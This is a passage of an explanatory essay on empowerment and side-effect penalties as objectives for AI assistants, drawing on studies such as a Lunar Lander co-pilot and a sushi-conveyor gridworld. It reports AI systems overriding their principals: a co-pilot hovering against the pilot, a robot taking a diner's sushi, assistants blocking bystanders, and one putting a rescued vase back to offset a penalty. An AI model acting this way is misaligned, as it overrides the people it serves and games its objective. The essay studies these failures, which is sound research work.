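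The second column is more realistic, since people's lives usually continue after they sign a contract. The landowner's unrelated decisions don't change the ranking, because power adds up across unrelated parts of her life. If her other affairs give her 3 bits every year, every figure in the second column falls to an eighth of its size and the order stays the same. As with the simple count, the ranking can change if the house itself gives her new options.

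Heitzig and Potham also describe a milder way to use the measure, in which an AI helps its principal in the ordinary way but takes only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's power in the long run. An action passes this test if the cost ahead is no greater than the cost of keeping today's level of power forever. For a landowner with a prompt AI, keeping today's level forever would cost 0.34/(1 − 0.9), or about 3.4. If she stays at 0 bits after the AI files, the cost ahead is 10, so filing fails the test. With an AI that never files, she has 0 bits today, and keeping that level forever would also cost 10, so filing passes the test only for an AI that never files.

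### The debate about hoarding

In 2022, commenters on Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* raised the same problem without having seen these formulas. The essay argued that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and only has to empower people. It reasoned that whatever someone wants in the distant future, the best way to get it usually starts with gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. An AI that plans far enough ahead to increase their power would therefore do much the same as one that plans for their actual goals.

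Charlie Steiner objected that such an AI would ignore what people want to use their power for, and would even oppose their using it, because using power can mean spending it. Steiner thought the AI would do best to persuade or alter people to want power for its own sake, so that people with very different aims would all end up alike. Steven Byrnes also worried that the AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. Byrnes asked how a formula could distinguish an AI that spends Monday earning money for someone from one that spends Monday making that person hungrier for power, since both leave the person with more resources from Tuesday onwards.

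Cannell agreed that planning for the long term favours saving over spending, and suggested matching the AI's discount rate to the human one. This would help the landowner little. An AI that counts nominal options never files at any discount factor above 0, and one that counts usable options still keeps her waiting for years when its discount factor matches hers. Cannell also conceded that too much discounting would undo the agreement between power and goals on which the essay depends. So empowerment best stands in for a person's goals when the AI discounts little, which is also when the delays are longest. Cannell expected people to become even more patient if technology freed them from ageing and death, which would lengthen the delays further.

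A second reply was that most spending converts one kind of power into another. Someone who pays for an evening with friends has less money but stronger friendships, and a tourist who pays for a submarine trip gains knowledge and a good story. This is a better answer, and it corresponds to a house that gives the landowner more than 1 bit a year. Many purchases that count as losses under a narrow measure of power would count as gains under a wider one, but the AI would approve of them only for the power they bring. Cannell admitted that some spending converts into nothing, such as an expensive meal that someone eats alone at home. The proposal for these cases was that the AI learn people's short-term values and use empowerment for the long term. Such an AI still has to work out what people want, at least for the near future, and selling a house or signing a building contract affects both the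 near future and the distant one.

Another commenter, Zhao, had considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it partly because of this problem. Zhao argued that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences, even if they lose power by doing so. One of Zhao's examples was protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. They give up nearly all their freedom of movement, and the protest is effective because they can't leave.

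Zhao didn't think a cutoff between the short and the long term would help. If it comes too early, the AI neglects the future, and if it comes too late, the AI never lets anyone spend their money. A fixed cutoff also produces odd behaviour around that date, and Zhao saw no easy way to build one that adapts. This doesn't prove that no cutoff can work, but it fits the landowner's case, where the AI files at once only when it gives the future almost no weight.

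Zhao also considered an AI that usually protects options and switches to helping once it detects that a person means to commit, but doubted that this would work either. As evidence that the problem was real, Zhao cited an experiment in which an AI co-pilot hovered instead of letting its pilot land. Cannell replied that the game used in the experiment was too short to show how an AI pursuing long-run empowerment would act.

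## Experiments in which the objective stopped a person from acting

The hovering co-pilot that Zhao cited comes from *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment") by Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), which trained an AI to help people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The co-pilot nearly doubled the share of successful landings when it received a small bonus for the player's empowerment, but it kept the craft in the air when the bonus was large.

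In another set of experiments, a simulated robot that lost points for irreversible changes took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it. Researchers found a way to prevent this, but it works only if the diner can get the sushi without the robot's help.

### A co-pilot for landing a spacecraft

The co-pilot received the player's commands and could replace them, but only when it rated a command worse than its own best one by more than a set margin. It earned points for landing at the right site without seeing where the site was. It had to work that out from the lander's motion and the player's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues then added a bonus:

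Reward = landing reward + c × empowerment bonus

The weight c sets how much the bonus counts. Calculating empowerment during a live game would take too long, so *AvE* (2020) uses a quicker substitute. A computer simulates ten flights from the lander's current state with random thruster commands, and the bonus is the variance of their final positions. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that flights starting close to the landing site will often end there, so the bonus is small where the player wants to be.

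Variance also rises when results vary for reasons the person can't control. The same reviewer compared using a pedestrian crossing, which almost certainly ends on the other side of the road, with jaywalking, which can end in many ways. A robotic wheelchair that maximized this bonus might therefore choose to jaywalk. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

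The co-pilot was first tested with simulated pilots, using weights on the bonus from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. One pilot chose the wrong command 30% of the time. It landed in about 12% of its games when flying alone, 9% with a co-pilot trained without the bonus, and 31% with one trained with the bonus. For a pilot that usually repeated its last command, the bonus made almost no difference.

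Twenty people then played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with each co-pilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed in 17% of games without the bonus and 33% with it. With the bonus, they also agreed more strongly that the co-pilot had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher too, but not by a statistically significant amount. Their comments suggested that the bonus made the craft steadier but gave them less control over its sideways movement, though most of them could cope with this.

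At higher weights, the co-pilot tended to override the player and hover. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a landing earns 100 points and ends the game, and the co-pilot's discount factor is 0.99 per step. Hovering for one step and then landing is worth 99 points plus the weighted bonus for that step. The co-pilot lands if that bonus is 0.5 points, but if its designers make the weight ten times larger, the bonus becomes 5 points and hovering is worth more than landing. Hovering will still be worth more at the next step, so the co-pilot keeps deferring the landing, as the landowner's AI deferred her house.

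The co-pilot's designers also gave a simpler example, in which a person's goal is inside a tunnel. She can walk in any direction outside the tunnel but only forwards or back inside it. She has to give up empowerment to reach her goal, so an assistant that maximized only empowerment would keep her out.

### A badly set weight or an unsafe goal

Cannell blamed the hovering on a badly set parameter. Nearly every machine-learning system fails at some settings, and this one did what its designers wanted at others. Cannell also objected to the short game, because hovering maximizes empowerment only in the short run. If the fuel could run out, a crash would kill the pilot, and a safe landing would lead to years of further work, an AI that planned for long-run empowerment would land.

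Zhao replied that this missed the point, because supporters of empowerment had presented it as something an AI could safely maximize. If the AI gets worse when it gives empowerment more weight, then empowerment is not a safe target, and designers have to balance it against what the person wants.

The study's design supports Zhao on this point. The co-pilot had a reason to land the craft only because Du and colleagues rewarded it for landing. The reviewer who raised the jaywalking case also asked why the reward included landing at all, when the method was meant to work without being given the person's goal. At the best weight, the bonus helped people reach a goal the designers had already supplied, which is useful but much less than Cannell hoped for from empowerment.

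Cannell's longer mission would probably end the hovering, since risk and the prospect of new options also weakened the case for holding back the landowner's contract. But the AI still wouldn't help a pilot who wanted to land on a bare rock and stay there.

Du and colleagues did not compare different horizons, so the experiment doesn't show how much a longer one would help. They also described the hovering in words but gave no landing rates for the higher weights, so the study shows that the failure can happen but not how quickly it sets in as the weight rises. Another reviewer asked for a more thorough account of how the weight affects behaviour.

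### Later tests of empowering assistants

Du and colleagues also tested their idea in a gridworld, a simulated board on which agents move from square to square. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle, and an assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to guess which square she wanted to reach, with every square as a candidate, got her there only 50% of the time, because it sometimes put a block on that square. An assistant that maximized her empowerment always succeeded. The guessing assistant also always succeeded when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right, and she then arrived in about half as many steps as with the empowerment-maximizing assistant.

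Myers and colleagues repeated this test with more blocks and found that Du's method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also tried Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one cramped kitchen, Du's method scored about 5 points, a random assistant 69, and their own empowerment method 91. These results suggest that the variance stand-in works badly in complicated settings. They don't show whether a better estimate of empowerment would stop an assistant from blocking people's decisions, and Myers and colleagues warn that it might not. They don't want an assistant to hinder a family from having a child, for example, even though the family can then travel to fewer places on holiday.

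In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people played Lunar Lander with a co-pilot that had no empowerment bonus. Alone, they landed at the right site in 14% of games and crashed in about 86%. With the co-pilot, they landed in 68% and crashed in under 4%, but they had less autonomy. The remaining 28% of games ended in neither a crash nor a successful landing, compared with 0.2% when people flew alone. So even a co-pilot with no empowerment bonus can prevent crashes without completing the landing. To measure the bonus's effect, researchers would have to run the same co-pilot with the bonus set at several weights.

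The most encouraging result comes from computer programming. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. During training, another language model estimated how likely each stretch of human-written code was, and the assistant learned to continue only while that likelihood stayed above a threshold. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

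This assistant leaves decisions to the person, as supporters of empowerment hope, but Ellis and colleagues gave it little opportunity to do anything else. The programmer can accept a suggestion, reject it or declare the program finished, and the assistant can't override these choices. Its training only determines how long each suggestion should be. The training doesn't add up the programmer's empowerment over future steps, so the assistant has no total to maintain by keeping the program unfinished.

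An assistant can also take control away from someone it isn't serving. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 400 randomly generated layouts of a small grid. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do, an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than one that moved at random. In one case, the assistant pushed boxes towards the square the bystander wanted to reach and then stood on that square for the rest of the episode.

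Having the assistant pursue its guess at the user's goal, instead of the user's empowerment, did not help. It disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, most often when it could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, but the user achieved less.

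### The robot and the sushi

In these layouts, the bystander lost control as a by-product of the AI helping someone else. A penalty for lost options, however, can give an AI a direct reason to stop other people from acting. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in a small simulated restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along a conveyor belt each time the robot acts, and a hungry diner eats it if it reaches the end. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can reach it just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

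Eating the sushi can't be undone, so a robot that loses points for irreversible changes may take the dish away, even though it has no use for it. This is an example of interference, where an AI prevents changes that other people would have made.

Krakovna and colleagues gave the robot this reward at each step:

Reward = task reward − β × penalty

The weight β sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty compares the current state of the world with another state, called the baseline, and they tried three:

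- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the robot began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing since it began.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the robot had done everything it did up to its last action, and then nothing for that one step.

They also needed a measure of how far the current state is from the baseline. Their main proposal, relative reachability, starts from how easily the robot can get from one state x to another state y:

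R(x; y) = the maximum of E[γᴺ]

Penalty = the average over all states s of max{R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0}

N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor, and the maximum is over everything the robot might do. R is 1 if the robot is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, and gains don't offset losses. The penalty is based on what the robot could reach, as a proxy for what people could reach.

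A simplified version of the example ignores the exact positions of the robot and the dish, so the sushi is either on the belt, on the counter or eaten. The robot can move it between belt and counter, and γ is 1, so all that matters is whether a state can be reached. All three states are reachable until the diner eats the sushi, after which only the eaten state is. With the starting-state baseline, letting the diner eat therefore incurs a penalty of (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. Moving the dish to the counter incurs no penalty, so the robot moves it.

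With the inaction baseline, the diner also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the robot receives no penalty for letting it happen and has no reason to interfere. The stepwise baseline has the same effect because the dish in the comparison world keeps moving towards the diner at every step.

Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with two other measures. Unreachability is 1 − R(now; baseline), so it only considers how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Attainable utility comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, and replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions, each of which describes something the agent might be told to pursue:

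Penalty = the average over reward functions r of |V(baseline; r) − V(now; r)|

V is the most reward the agent could collect from that state if it pursued r. In this form, the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure in the restaurant and in two other small worlds:

| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps a rescued vase safe | Avoids trapping a box |
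|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Yes | Only without discounting | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | Only if it ignores gains and does not discount | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
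| Attainable utility | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Yes | Not reliably | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability passes the sushi test only because the belt keeps moving, so the robot can never return to the starting state and receives the full penalty whatever it does. The same flaw makes it fail the box test. The robot has to push a box out of its way, and pushing it in either direction rules out a return to the starting state, so the robot has no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner where it will stay for good.

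The vase test shows why Krakovna and colleagues did not settle for the simpler inaction baseline. The robot earns points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase differs from the baseline, and the robot is penalized for as long as that difference lasts. The robot therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which they call offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents this because it penalizes each action only once, when the robot takes it.

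Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in another test, where a pallet moved towards a person and the agent could block it on the way to its goal. Of the versions they compared, only the one with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later gave interference a formal definition. They remove the task reward and ask whether the agent could score more by doing something other than following its default course, such as doing nothing. If it could, it has an incentive to interfere. In their simplest example, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent stops it, and nothing leads back. The agent earns a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities that the future task will require state 0 or state 1. The agent has an incentive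 to interfere whenever:

F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the robot has a reason to take the sushi unless a future task is at least 100 times as likely to require eaten sushi as uneaten sushi. So an agent that values future possibilities will nearly always have this incentive if its objective doesn't correct for what would have happened without the agent.

In a repeat of the sushi test, an agent without a baseline interfered once in every episode, and an agent with one never did. When the agents used a neural network to estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly, the one without a baseline interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode, and the one with a baseline 0.05 times. The paper also proves that its baseline removes the incentive to interfere in any world without chance events.

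The same correction is harder to apply to empowerment. In both papers, Krakovna and colleagues note that an AI maximizing empowerment would also have a reason to interfere. Penalizing only a fall in empowerment below a baseline would miss some harms, because empowerment depends on how many states the person can reach, not on which ones. If a robot destroyed a vase but put a dish of sushi in its place, the person's empowerment might not change.

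### When the principal asks the AI to do it

The inaction baselines protect the diner because the belt delivers the sushi. If there were no belt and the diner asked the robot to serve sushi from the counter, the sushi would stay uneaten unless the robot acted. Serving it would then be a change that the robot causes, and the penalty would be 2/3 under every baseline, even though the diner wants the meal in both cases. If the robot earned 50 points for serving the meal and the task then ended, it would serve the diner only if β were below 75.

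The landowner would have the same problem. An AI with the stepwise baseline would have no reason to stop her from posting the building contract herself, because the house would then go up even if the AI did nothing. If she asked the AI to post it, the plot would stay empty unless the AI acted, so the AI would count posting it as a loss of two of her three options.

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty in such cases, so that a robot asked for an omelette will still break eggs. This works if the designers have set β correctly for the request. In each experimental world, the researchers tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Tuning β this way is reasonable in a gridworld, where the researchers know which behaviour they want, but it is much harder for a general assistant, which will get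 requests that its designers did not foresee.

In Turner and colleagues' version, the outcome can depend sharply on the penalty's weight, λ. They divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its other possible aims, so losing all of that ability gives a penalty of 1 before weighting. In their test worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can pursue nothing else. The agent therefore earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses λ, for a net reward of 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, the agent, like the hovering co-pilot, never finishes its task.

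The stepwise baseline also treats doing nothing as harmless, though it often isn't. If an AI is driving along a winding road and does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling the passenger's coffee closes no options, so the AI has no reason to avoid it. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna and colleagues see no easy way to define such defaults for every task.

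In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues went back to recommending a comparison with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start, because they had found another problem with the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

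That change brings back offsetting, so an agent could again rescue a vase and then put it back on the belt. They suggest preventing this through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact. They think it is reasonable to expect designers to specify which effects are part of the task, even if nobody can list every effect to avoid. In the landowner's case, the AI would need to know that she wants the house before it could treat the loss of the empty plot as part of its job.

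*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight λ while the system is running, so designers don't have to guess a fixed value in advance. The method has a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but designers still need a way to decide which outcomes are undesirable. The empty plot, for example, is undesirable only if the landowner wanted a house.

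## Promises and other ways of binding oneself

When the landowner signs for a house, losing the workshop is a side effect of getting what she wants. Sometimes a person wants to lose an option. A borrower gives up the power to default so that a lender will trust her, and someone who overspends puts savings where she can't touch them.

An AI that protects open options may obstruct both the borrower and the saver. It is less likely to obstruct the borrower, because her promise changes what someone else does, and some measures can count the options this creates. The saver only wants to remove a temptation, which creates no new options.

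### A loan that depends on a promise

Suppose the landowner must borrow $100,000 to pay for either building. A lender wants $110,000 back over ten years, and no court would force her to repay the loan. Either building would be worth $150,000 to her.

| What happens | Landowner's gain | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | $0 | $0 |
| She borrows and repays | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| She borrows and defaults | $150,000 | −$100,000 |

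Once a borrower has the money, she does better by defaulting. The lender knows this and refuses to lend, so she gets nothing. If she can sign an irrevocable order for her employer to pay part of her wages straight to the lender, default becomes impossible and the lender agrees. She ends up $40,000 better off because she gave up the option to default, which was her most profitable choice.

If we take the loan for granted, she has five possible outcomes: a house with the debt paid or unpaid, a workshop with the debt paid or unpaid, and an empty plot. The order removes the two with an unpaid debt, so her nominal options fall from five to three. But the lender never lends without the order, so without it she can get only the empty plot. The order therefore raises her usable options from one to three.

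A measure therefore has to include the lender's reaction. Goal-attainment power includes other people's behaviour, but Heitzig and Potham average that behaviour over all the goals those people might have. The average includes lenders who don't mind losing money, so the AI may expect some loans to go ahead without any order and undervalue the promise.

The measure also has to look far enough ahead. Say the lender pays out loans each spring, so an order signed this spring brings the money next spring, while the employer starts diverting her wages at once. Until now she could spend or save that part of her wages, which the AI counts as 1 bit a year. After signing she has 0 bits this year. From next spring she can choose between a house, a workshop and an empty plot, which is 1.58 bits. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

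Never sign: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

Sign now: 0 + 1.58 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) ≈ 14.3

Signing scores higher whenever the AI's discount factor is above about 0.63. An AI with a lower factor counts the promise as a loss and has a reason to stop her. But in the earlier example, the AI filed her building contract promptly only when its factor was below about 0.13, and the threshold was lower still if she was patient. In these examples, an AI with a single discount factor can't both let her make the promise and get her the house without delay.

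The figure of 14.3 also depends on her leaving the loan untouched year after year. If she borrows and builds at the first opportunity, she has 1.58 bits that spring and then 0 until she has paid off the debt and her wages are free again. Her total is then about 4.6, well below the 10 for never signing. A far-sighted AI would help her secure the offer of a loan and then try to keep her from using it, unless the building itself gave her enough new options.

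### Promises in a negotiation

The economist Thomas Schelling made this kind of self-binding central to the study of bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

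Suppose that without the bet the buyer would have paid $16,000, $17,000, $18,000, $19,000 or $20,000, each with equal probability. The buyer's empowerment is 1 bit with or without the bet, because it depends only on the choice between buying and walking away. Goal-attainment power rises if we treat the bet as ruling out the higher prices. Before the bet, the buyer can reach each price with a chance of one fifth and can walk away for certain, so with ζ at 2 and no discounting, power is log₂(1 + 5 × 0.04), or 0.26 bits. Afterwards, the buyer can be certain of either paying $16,000 or walking away, and power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, because one certain price adds more to the measure than five uncertain ones. Power would have risen just as much if the bet had fixed the price at $20,000.

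Self-binding can also protect people from threats. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) mentions the time lock on a bank vault. If the staff can't open the vault at night, a robber gains nothing by threatening them. An AI that counted only what the staff can do would have reason to remove the lock.

These devices fail if the other side doesn't know about them, and Schelling calls an invisible commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. They also fail if someone can undo them. In the house example, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. An assistant that always looks for ways to undo commitments creates the same weakness. If the lender expects the landowner's AI to look for a way to cancel the wage order, the order is poor security and the lender won't lend the money, even if the AI never blocks her promise.

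An AI would still have good reason to question some promises. Schelling points out that two parties who bargain by letter may each sign a final offer before the other's arrives, leaving both committed to incompatible positions and no sale. Checking whether the other side has already committed would serve the principal well and take only a day.

### Larger and smaller menus

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so he can hear the sirens without steering towards them. The ropes only take away something he could otherwise do, and have no effect on the sirens.

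Economists describe such cases with menus, where a person first picks a menu and later picks one item from it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who regard a menu as at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. They may also strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone, because they don't yet know what they will want. The economist Sadowski writes Kreps's value for a menu A as:

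V(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u_s(x)

Each s is a taste the person might turn out to have, μ(s) is the weight on that taste, and u_s(x) is how much she would then like item x. The maximum is taken over the items in A. Suppose the landowner has a 60% chance of wanting a house next spring and a 40% chance of wanting a workshop, and that she would value the one she wants at 10 and the other at 2. A menu with only the house is worth 6.8, one with only the workshop is worth 5.2, and one with both is worth 10. The menu with both is worth more because she can choose after she learns her taste, like the homeowner who waited to hear about the railway station.

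Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, studied the opposite case. In their terms, a person has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Their value for a menu is:

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are over the items in A. u is how good each item is by her considered judgement, and v is how strongly it tempts her when available. She picks the item with the highest u + v. The subtracted term is the strongest temptation on the menu, so whenever she resists it, she gets less value from the item she picks.

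Say the landowner means to save a bonus from work for her house, but she could spend it on a holiday instead. Saving is worth 10 to her and doesn't tempt her at all. The holiday is worth 4, with a temptation of either 3 or 8.

| Menu | Value if the temptation is 3 | Value if the temptation is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Save only | 10 | 10 |
| Save or take the holiday | 7 | 4 |
| Take the holiday only | 4 | 4 |

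With the weaker temptation she still saves the money, but the effort of resisting leaves her 3 worse off, while with the stronger one she books the holiday. In both cases she would be better off without the option of the holiday, even though she could have saved with it there. An AI that watched only her behaviour would miss this in the milder case, because she saves with or without the lock.

Most people have both kinds of preference. The landowner may want to keep the choice between a house and a workshop but have the holiday ruled out. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can't describe both preferences together, because it requires a combined menu to rank no higher than the better of its two parts. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's analysis to people who want flexibility in some contingencies and commitment in others.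 *Temptation Driven Preferences*, by the same three economists, argues that Gul and Pesendorfer's condition also excludes plausible forms of temptation, such as two temptations that are worse together than either is alone.

### Why most measures can't favour the smaller menu

Suppose M is a measure of options that never falls when a menu gains an item. If a larger menu A contains a smaller menu B, we can turn B into A by adding the missing items one at a time. M never falls at any step, so M(A) is at least as large as M(B), whatever the person thinks of the items.

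The proof covers counting, because a longer list has a higher count. It also covers empowerment, because the formula can give an extra action a probability of zero, so adding one can't lower the maximum. Removing the holiday from the landowner's options for her bonus cuts her count from two to one and her empowerment from 1 bit to 0. The proof also covers Kreps's formula, since a maximum never falls when there is more to choose from. An AI that valued the landowner's menus by that formula would have no reason to help her lock the money away, even if it knew every taste she might develop.

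Goal-attainment power escapes the proof, because it can fall when extra options lead to more mistakes. Whether it favours removing a temptation depends on how many other goals the temptation spoils. Suppose the landowner always gets the holiday if that is her goal, but if she has one of n other goals, she resists the holiday with probability q. Without the holiday she reaches any of the n goals for certain. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, her power is:

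With the holiday available: log₂(1 + nq²)

With the holiday removed: log₂ n

If saving is her only other goal (n = 1), removing the holiday never raises her power. At best it leaves her power unchanged, when she is certain to give in. With two other goals, removing it raises her power if she resists less than about 71% of the time. With ten, the threshold is about 95%.

The measure can favour a lock on something that disrupts much of a person's life, such as a drug, which is an advantage over counting and empowerment. But the AI would refuse the lock to a woman who only wants to save. It would also impose one on a woman with ten possible goals who has been looking forward to her holiday, because it has no beliefs about which goals are hers.

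### Savings accounts that people can't open

Some bank customers in the Philippines have chosen to limit their own options by restricting access to their savings. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank on Mindanao to design an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings target the customer picked (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary account, so customers got nothing extra for accepting the restriction. The bank made exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family or a move out of the area.

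The researchers surveyed 1,777 current or former customers, then offered the account to a randomly chosen 710 of them, and 202 (28%) accepted. The survey had asked people whether they would rather have 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and whether they would rather have 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. Someone who takes the early money in the first question but waits in the second is impatient only about the present, and may know that she will spend money she means to save. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. The difference for men was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

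After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people assigned to be offered a locked account than in a control group that received no offer. The difference was 411 pesos, or about $8, and was significant only at the 10% level. Another group received the same home visit and encouragement to save, but no offer of the locked account. People assigned to the offer were more likely than this group to have increased their savings at all, but the difference in average gains was not statistically significant. Half of the locked accounts never received a deposit after the first.

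More tellingly, when customers became free to withdraw their money, the owners of 109 of the 110 accounts that had reached their chosen date left it in and renewed the restriction. All six people who had reached a savings target did the same. After months of having fewer options, these customers still preferred the restriction.

Ashraf and colleagues considered whether women used the account to keep money away from husbands or relatives. If so, the lock would work like the landowner's wage order, by changing what other people can demand. Married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, which suggests that husbands were not the main reason. But single women in the region often live with extended families, and may have wanted to keep money from them. Some customers may have had both motives.

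A measure with a long time horizon might rate the account well simply because savings pay for things later. It would then count it as a loss when the customers spent the money, though nearly half of them were saving for Christmas, a birthday or some other celebration.

People who bind themselves can also make mistakes. In another Philippine experiment, with 913 people, the economist Anett John offered an account that required regular instalments, with a savings plan and a default penalty that each customer chose. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, take-up was 27% for this account and 42% for one that restricted withdrawals. Of those who signed up for John's account, 55% defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they chose penalties too small to overcome their lack of self-control. An AI that helped everyone commit on request would have helped many of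 these customers sign a contract that cost them money. It would have been more useful to ask whether the penalty was large enough or, for some customers, to advise against signing.

### Paying to keep useless doors open

People also hold on to options they would do better to lose. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had volunteers play a computer game with three rooms, each behind a door, and a fixed number of clicks. A click inside a room paid a small random sum, while a click on a door moved the player to another room and paid nothing. For some players, every click shrank the doors to the other two rooms, and a door left unvisited for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

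In the first experiment, 157 players had 100 clicks each. All three rooms paid 3 cents per click on average, so the most profitable plan was to stay in one room. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average and gave up 14% of their possible earnings. The other players switched 7.5 times on average and gave up 8%.

The players did not know at first that the rooms paid equally, so some of this switching was a sensible way to learn. In a second experiment, with 50 clicks per player, the researchers told some players that the averages were the same and let others practise first. Both groups switched less, but the threat of losing a door had as much effect as before. The effect also persisted when each switch cost an extra 3 cents.

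The last experiment tested whether players wanted flexibility or simply disliked watching a door disappear. Some players could bring back a vanished door for no more than the usual cost of switching. Although they could always return to any room, they still switched about 10.4 times, compared with 6.1 times for players with permanent doors and 12.8 times for players whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss explains the switching more than a wish for flexibility does.

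An AI that counted reachable rooms would have done better than people when reactivation was free, because it would have registered no loss. When doors vanished for good, it could have made the same mistake as the players and spent their clicks on rooms that were no better than the one they were in. The results also point to a risk in training an AI on human approval, since people may welcome an assistant that keeps every door open without noticing that it lowers their earnings.

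### When the AI binds itself

Heitzig and Potham discuss commitments made by the AI rather than by the person. Their Proposition 9 concerns an AI that can bind itself at the outset to any fixed plan for what it will do in every situation, including after each possible order. The person is perfectly rational but doesn't know what the AI will do, and she gives some probability to every action it hasn't ruled out. None of her possible goals depends on whether it made a commitment. Under these conditions, an AI that fully maximizes long-term human power does at least as well by committing itself as by staying free, and usually better. The plan it commits to is the one it would have followed anyway.

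The proof compares the person's prospects with and without the commitment. The AI behaves the same way in both cases, so with the commitment she could still act as she would have without it and reach each goal with the same probability. But because she now knows what the AI will do, she may find a better way to act. Her chance of reaching each goal is therefore at least as high as it was without the commitment. Her power rises with each of these chances, and the AI's long-term total rises with her power.

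For example, suppose the landowner's AI has two unmarked buttons. One makes it file for a house and the other for a workshop, and she doesn't know which is which. Whichever building she wants, she has to guess, so her chance of getting it is one half. If she wants the plot empty, she can be certain of that by pressing neither. Leaving discounting aside, her power is log₂(1 + ¼ + ¼), or about 0.58 bits. If the AI labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels, her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Her empowerment is about 1.58 bits either way, because the buttons have different effects whether or not she knows which is which. An AI that maximized empowerment would therefore have no reason to label them.

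This result is good for anyone who has to plan around an AI. But the landowner can still reach every outcome she could reach before the commitment, whereas a promise or a lock removes something she could do. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that the plan is good. If the AI's best plan is to hold her building contract until the 22nd spring, it will bind itself to that plan, though she could at least arrange her life around the date.

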